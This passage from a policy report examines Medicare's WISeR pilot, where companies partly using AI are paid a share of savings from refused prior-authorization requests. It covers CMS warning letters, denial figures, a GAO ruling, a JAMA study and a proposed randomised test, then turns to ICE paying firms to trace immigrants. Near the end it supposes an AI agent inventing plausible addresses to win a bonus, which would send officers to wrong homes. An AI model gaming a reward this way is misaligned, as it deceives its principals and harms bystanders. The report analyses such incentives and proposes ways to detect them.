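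| Date of letter | Company and state | Problem | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days | It took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| 20 February | Innovaccer, Ohio | The online portal missed an extended deadline | None in the released records |
| 27 February | Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | It blamed a late start and technical faults, and said clinical reviews were unaffected |
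| 17 March | Virtix, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and CMS questioned its patterns of denials | None in the released records |

The payment rule is a poor explanation for most of these problems. A company earns money by refusing a request, not by leaving it undecided, and a rushed launch could easily cause backlogs and broken portals. A month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, according to records that EFF, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Automatic approvals would have earned the company nothing. In slides for Ohio doctors, Innovaccer and Ohio State Medical Association (2026) also report far more calls and messages than the company had expected.

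The letter to Virtix is more relevant. Blank or incomplete decision letters make it harder for a doctor to correct a refusal, which lowers q and raises the value of wrongful refusals. This does not show that Virtix left them blank on purpose. Virtix reports that its average response time fell from 8.97 days in the first weeks to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show whether the decisions were right.

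EFF found in the released records that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. All six companies work under the same payment formula, so the formula alone can't explain why one refuses more than another. They differ in their software, launch problems, mix of treatments and the doctors who send requests.

Figures from Texas, where Cohere Health reviews requests, are also hard to interpret. The company initially approved 62 percent of requests, rising to 84 percent after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis summarised by AASM, a professional body for sleep medicine. If software made the initial approvals, it passed 38 of every 100 requests to human reviewers, who approved 22 of them. That would be evidence that reviewers do not automatically agree with the software. If the 38 were instead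 formal refusals, doctors got more than half of them corrected. In either case, we do not know how many of the remaining 16 refusals were wrong.

The same analysis gives a national approval rate of 92 percent in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare run by private insurers. This is a weak comparison because CMS chose treatments for WISeR that it considered vulnerable to waste and fraud, so a lower approval rate would be expected if it chose well. Journalists have also struggled to get comparable figures from the companies. Cohere and Humata Health, the Oklahoma company, both referred questions about denial data to CMS, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

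Doctors and hospitals report harm from the process. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hospitals in the state also said that refusals often conflicted with clinical criteria and lacked a clear reason, according to a report from Senator Cantwell's office. In feedback on Innovaccer that EFF obtained, doctors in Ohio described patients waiting in severe pain for answers. These accounts deserve attention, but they come from people who chose to respond and who are paid for the treatments under review.

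Some of the burden on patients and doctors has little to do with AI or with denied requests. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for spinal injections. He arrived for one appointment, learned that he needed approval, and had to make the trip again. *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* (PYMNTS) reports that Medicare refused to pay some Arizona doctors because of a billing mismatch, even after Zyter had approved their requests. The payment formula leaves out burdens like these because the benchmark measures only what Medicare saves.

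### Who makes the decision

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office examined whether CMS should have sent Congress the notice creating WISeR before it took effect. The health department argued that the notice was guidance and changed nobody's rights. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) concludes that the notice was a rule and that CMS should have submitted it.

Officially, the regional contractor still approves or denies each claim. GAO reasoned that in practice the contractor has to follow the company's decision, so the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the company. GAO added that the new technology and the way the companies are paid could affect which claims Medicare approves. The decision is therefore not separate from the money, because the company that reviews the request also decides it and earns money from one of the two answers.

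Medicare's recovery auditors also earn a percentage, but they act after treatment, so a wrongful finding costs a hospital money. A wrongful WISeR refusal can leave a patient without care.

GAO was deciding a legal question about possible effects. It said the pilot's ultimate effects on coverage decisions were unclear, and it did not find that the payment rule had caused wrongful refusals.

### The fall in treatment

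The first study of WISeR's effects appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and their colleagues used a database of electronic health records from more than 300 million patients to compare use of the listed treatments in the six pilot states with use in the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it.

Use of spinal steroid injections, the most common of these treatments, fell by 15 percent relative to the trend elsewhere. Use of the other listed treatments fell by nearly 20 percent. The researchers also checked services that CMS had planned to include but left out. Use of those services did not fall significantly, which makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the drop, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*.

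The effect on injections weakened from about 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second. For the other treatments, it fell from 21 to 18 percent. The researchers suggest that the system began to work more smoothly, that doctors learned what it required, or both. If so, some patients who missed out in the first quarter probably met the coverage rules and lacked only the right paperwork. The effect may also have weakened because some patients received in spring the injection they should have had in winter.

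The study doesn't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Neprash calls this the key unanswered question. The fall in use doesn't measure refusals alone, because it also includes treatments for which doctors never requested approval, and companies earn nothing from those.

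The choice of comparison is an even greater limitation for assessing the payment rule. Neprash and colleagues compared states where companies review requests with states where nobody reviews requests for most of these treatments. A company paid a flat fee might have produced the same fall.

### The comparison that is missing

The letters, the denial figures, GAO's decision and the JAMA study do not show whether the payment rule caused any wrongful refusals. CMS describes WISeR partly as a test of a new way of paying reviewers, but it pays all six companies the same 25 percent for every treatment in every area. The pilot therefore has no differently paid group to compare them with, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the payment.

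CMS could create a comparison by randomly dividing the doctors in each state into two groups. The company would receive its usual percentage for refusing requests from the first group and a flat fee per request from the second. The software, clinicians and coverage rules would stay the same. Independent clinicians would then examine the refusals without knowing which group they came from. If the company wrongly refused 3 percent of requests in the first group and 2 percent in the second, the payment rule would be the likely cause of the difference.

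CMS would need about 3,800 requests in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. If companies refused a fifth of them, the clinicians would examine about 760 refusals per group. The pilot is easily large enough, since two companies issued more than 20,000 refusals in three months. The company would know which doctors were in which group, and might behave unusually well during the test. CMS could make that harder by running the test for a year or more and checking the company's automatic approval thresholds for both groups.

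The clinicians should obtain missing records instead of judging only the file the company had. Otherwise, a refusal over a missing scan would count as correct even if the scan showed that the patient needed the treatment. The clinicians should also examine some approvals, since a flat fee might lead a company to approve everything to avoid paying for a clinician.

An independent body can count wrongful refusals without waiting for appeals. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 13 percent of refused requests in Medicare Advantage met Medicare's coverage rules, according to AcademyHealth (2026). Medicare Advantage insurers also save money by refusing care, so this figure can't serve as the error rate of reviewers with no financial stake.

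A quicker comparison would use regional contractors, which already review requests for some hospital outpatient procedures in other states, including implanted spinal stimulators. Medicare pays these contractors for their costs. Reviewers could compare error rates for a treatment that both kinds of contractor handle. The result would be less certain than that of a randomised test, because the contractors also differ in technology and experience.

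### The funding dispute

Congress may end the pilot before anyone makes such a comparison. In June 2026 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. In July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The House bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

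That law expires on 11 December 2026. Opponents will have another chance to stop WISeR in the next spending bill, before Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. If the pilot survives, it could expand to more services. An internal planning document from June 2025, also among the records EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Delaying these services would be more dangerous than delaying most of those now in the pilot, and the payment for refusing an expensive one could be much larger.

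### Paying firms to locate immigrants

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, has also sought private companies' help in finding immigrants. This work is called skip tracing, a debt-collection term for finding someone who has moved. In October 2025 The Intercept reported on a notice in which ICE asked companies about locating immigrants in batches of 10,000, up to a million in total. ICE raised the possibility of bonuses, for example for supplying the correct address on the first attempt.

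That notice was a request for information, which agencies use to find out what companies can offer. It shows that ICE was interested in paying for results, but not that any signed contract includes a bonus. In December 2025, 404 Media reported that ICE had hired AI Solutions 87, a company that advertised AI agents for finding people and mapping their associates. The advertising does not show what the agents do for ICE or how ICE pays for their work.

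Critics call such companies bounty hunters. As this report uses the term, the label fits a company that earns a fixed sum for each person it finds, but not one that earns the same fee for every search whether or not it finds the person. The payment schedule in each contract would show how the company is paid.

A bounty for tracing has a better justification than WISeR's payment for refusals, because the work can resemble recapturing defendants who skip bail. If a court has ordered someone's removal and the order still stands, the tracing company only has to find the person, not judge the case. ICE officers decide whether to make an arrest, whereas a WISeR company effectively decides for itself whether to refuse.

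But a bonus for a correct address doesn't depend on whether ICE may still lawfully arrest the person. Suppose a company finds the right address for 9,000 of the 10,000 people in a batch, and 2 percent of those 9,000 have gained the right to stay since ICE compiled the list. The company would earn 180 bonuses for leading officers to people they should leave alone, and it would have no financial reason to report a court record showing that someone's status had changed. ICE could pay as much for such a record as for an address, and should check each person's status again before officers act.

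The other 1,000 addresses could lead officers to strangers' homes. A family in the wrong house can complain, but has no demand or refusal to appeal, so a clawback that depends on appeals would never take effect. ICE would have to record every wrong address itself and charge the company for it.

A bonus for finding a set share of people by a deadline would make guessing more attractive. Suppose a company needs 9,000 correct addresses for a $50,000 bonus and has found 8,900. If it submitted 200 doubtful addresses, each with an even chance of being right, it would have about a 50 percent chance of earning the bonus, and officers would probably go to about 100 wrong homes. An AI agent makes guessing easier because it can produce a plausible address for every name left on the list. It could also repeat one mistake many times, such as confusing people who share a name and birth year.

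ICE can measure such errors without sending officers to people's homes. In each batch, it can include people whose current addresses it has already confirmed, without telling the company which ones they are. It can also include some people whose cases have closed, to see whether the company reports the closures. If ICE required a stated probability for each address and paid by the accuracy formula set out earlier, the company would have a reason to admit when it is guessing.
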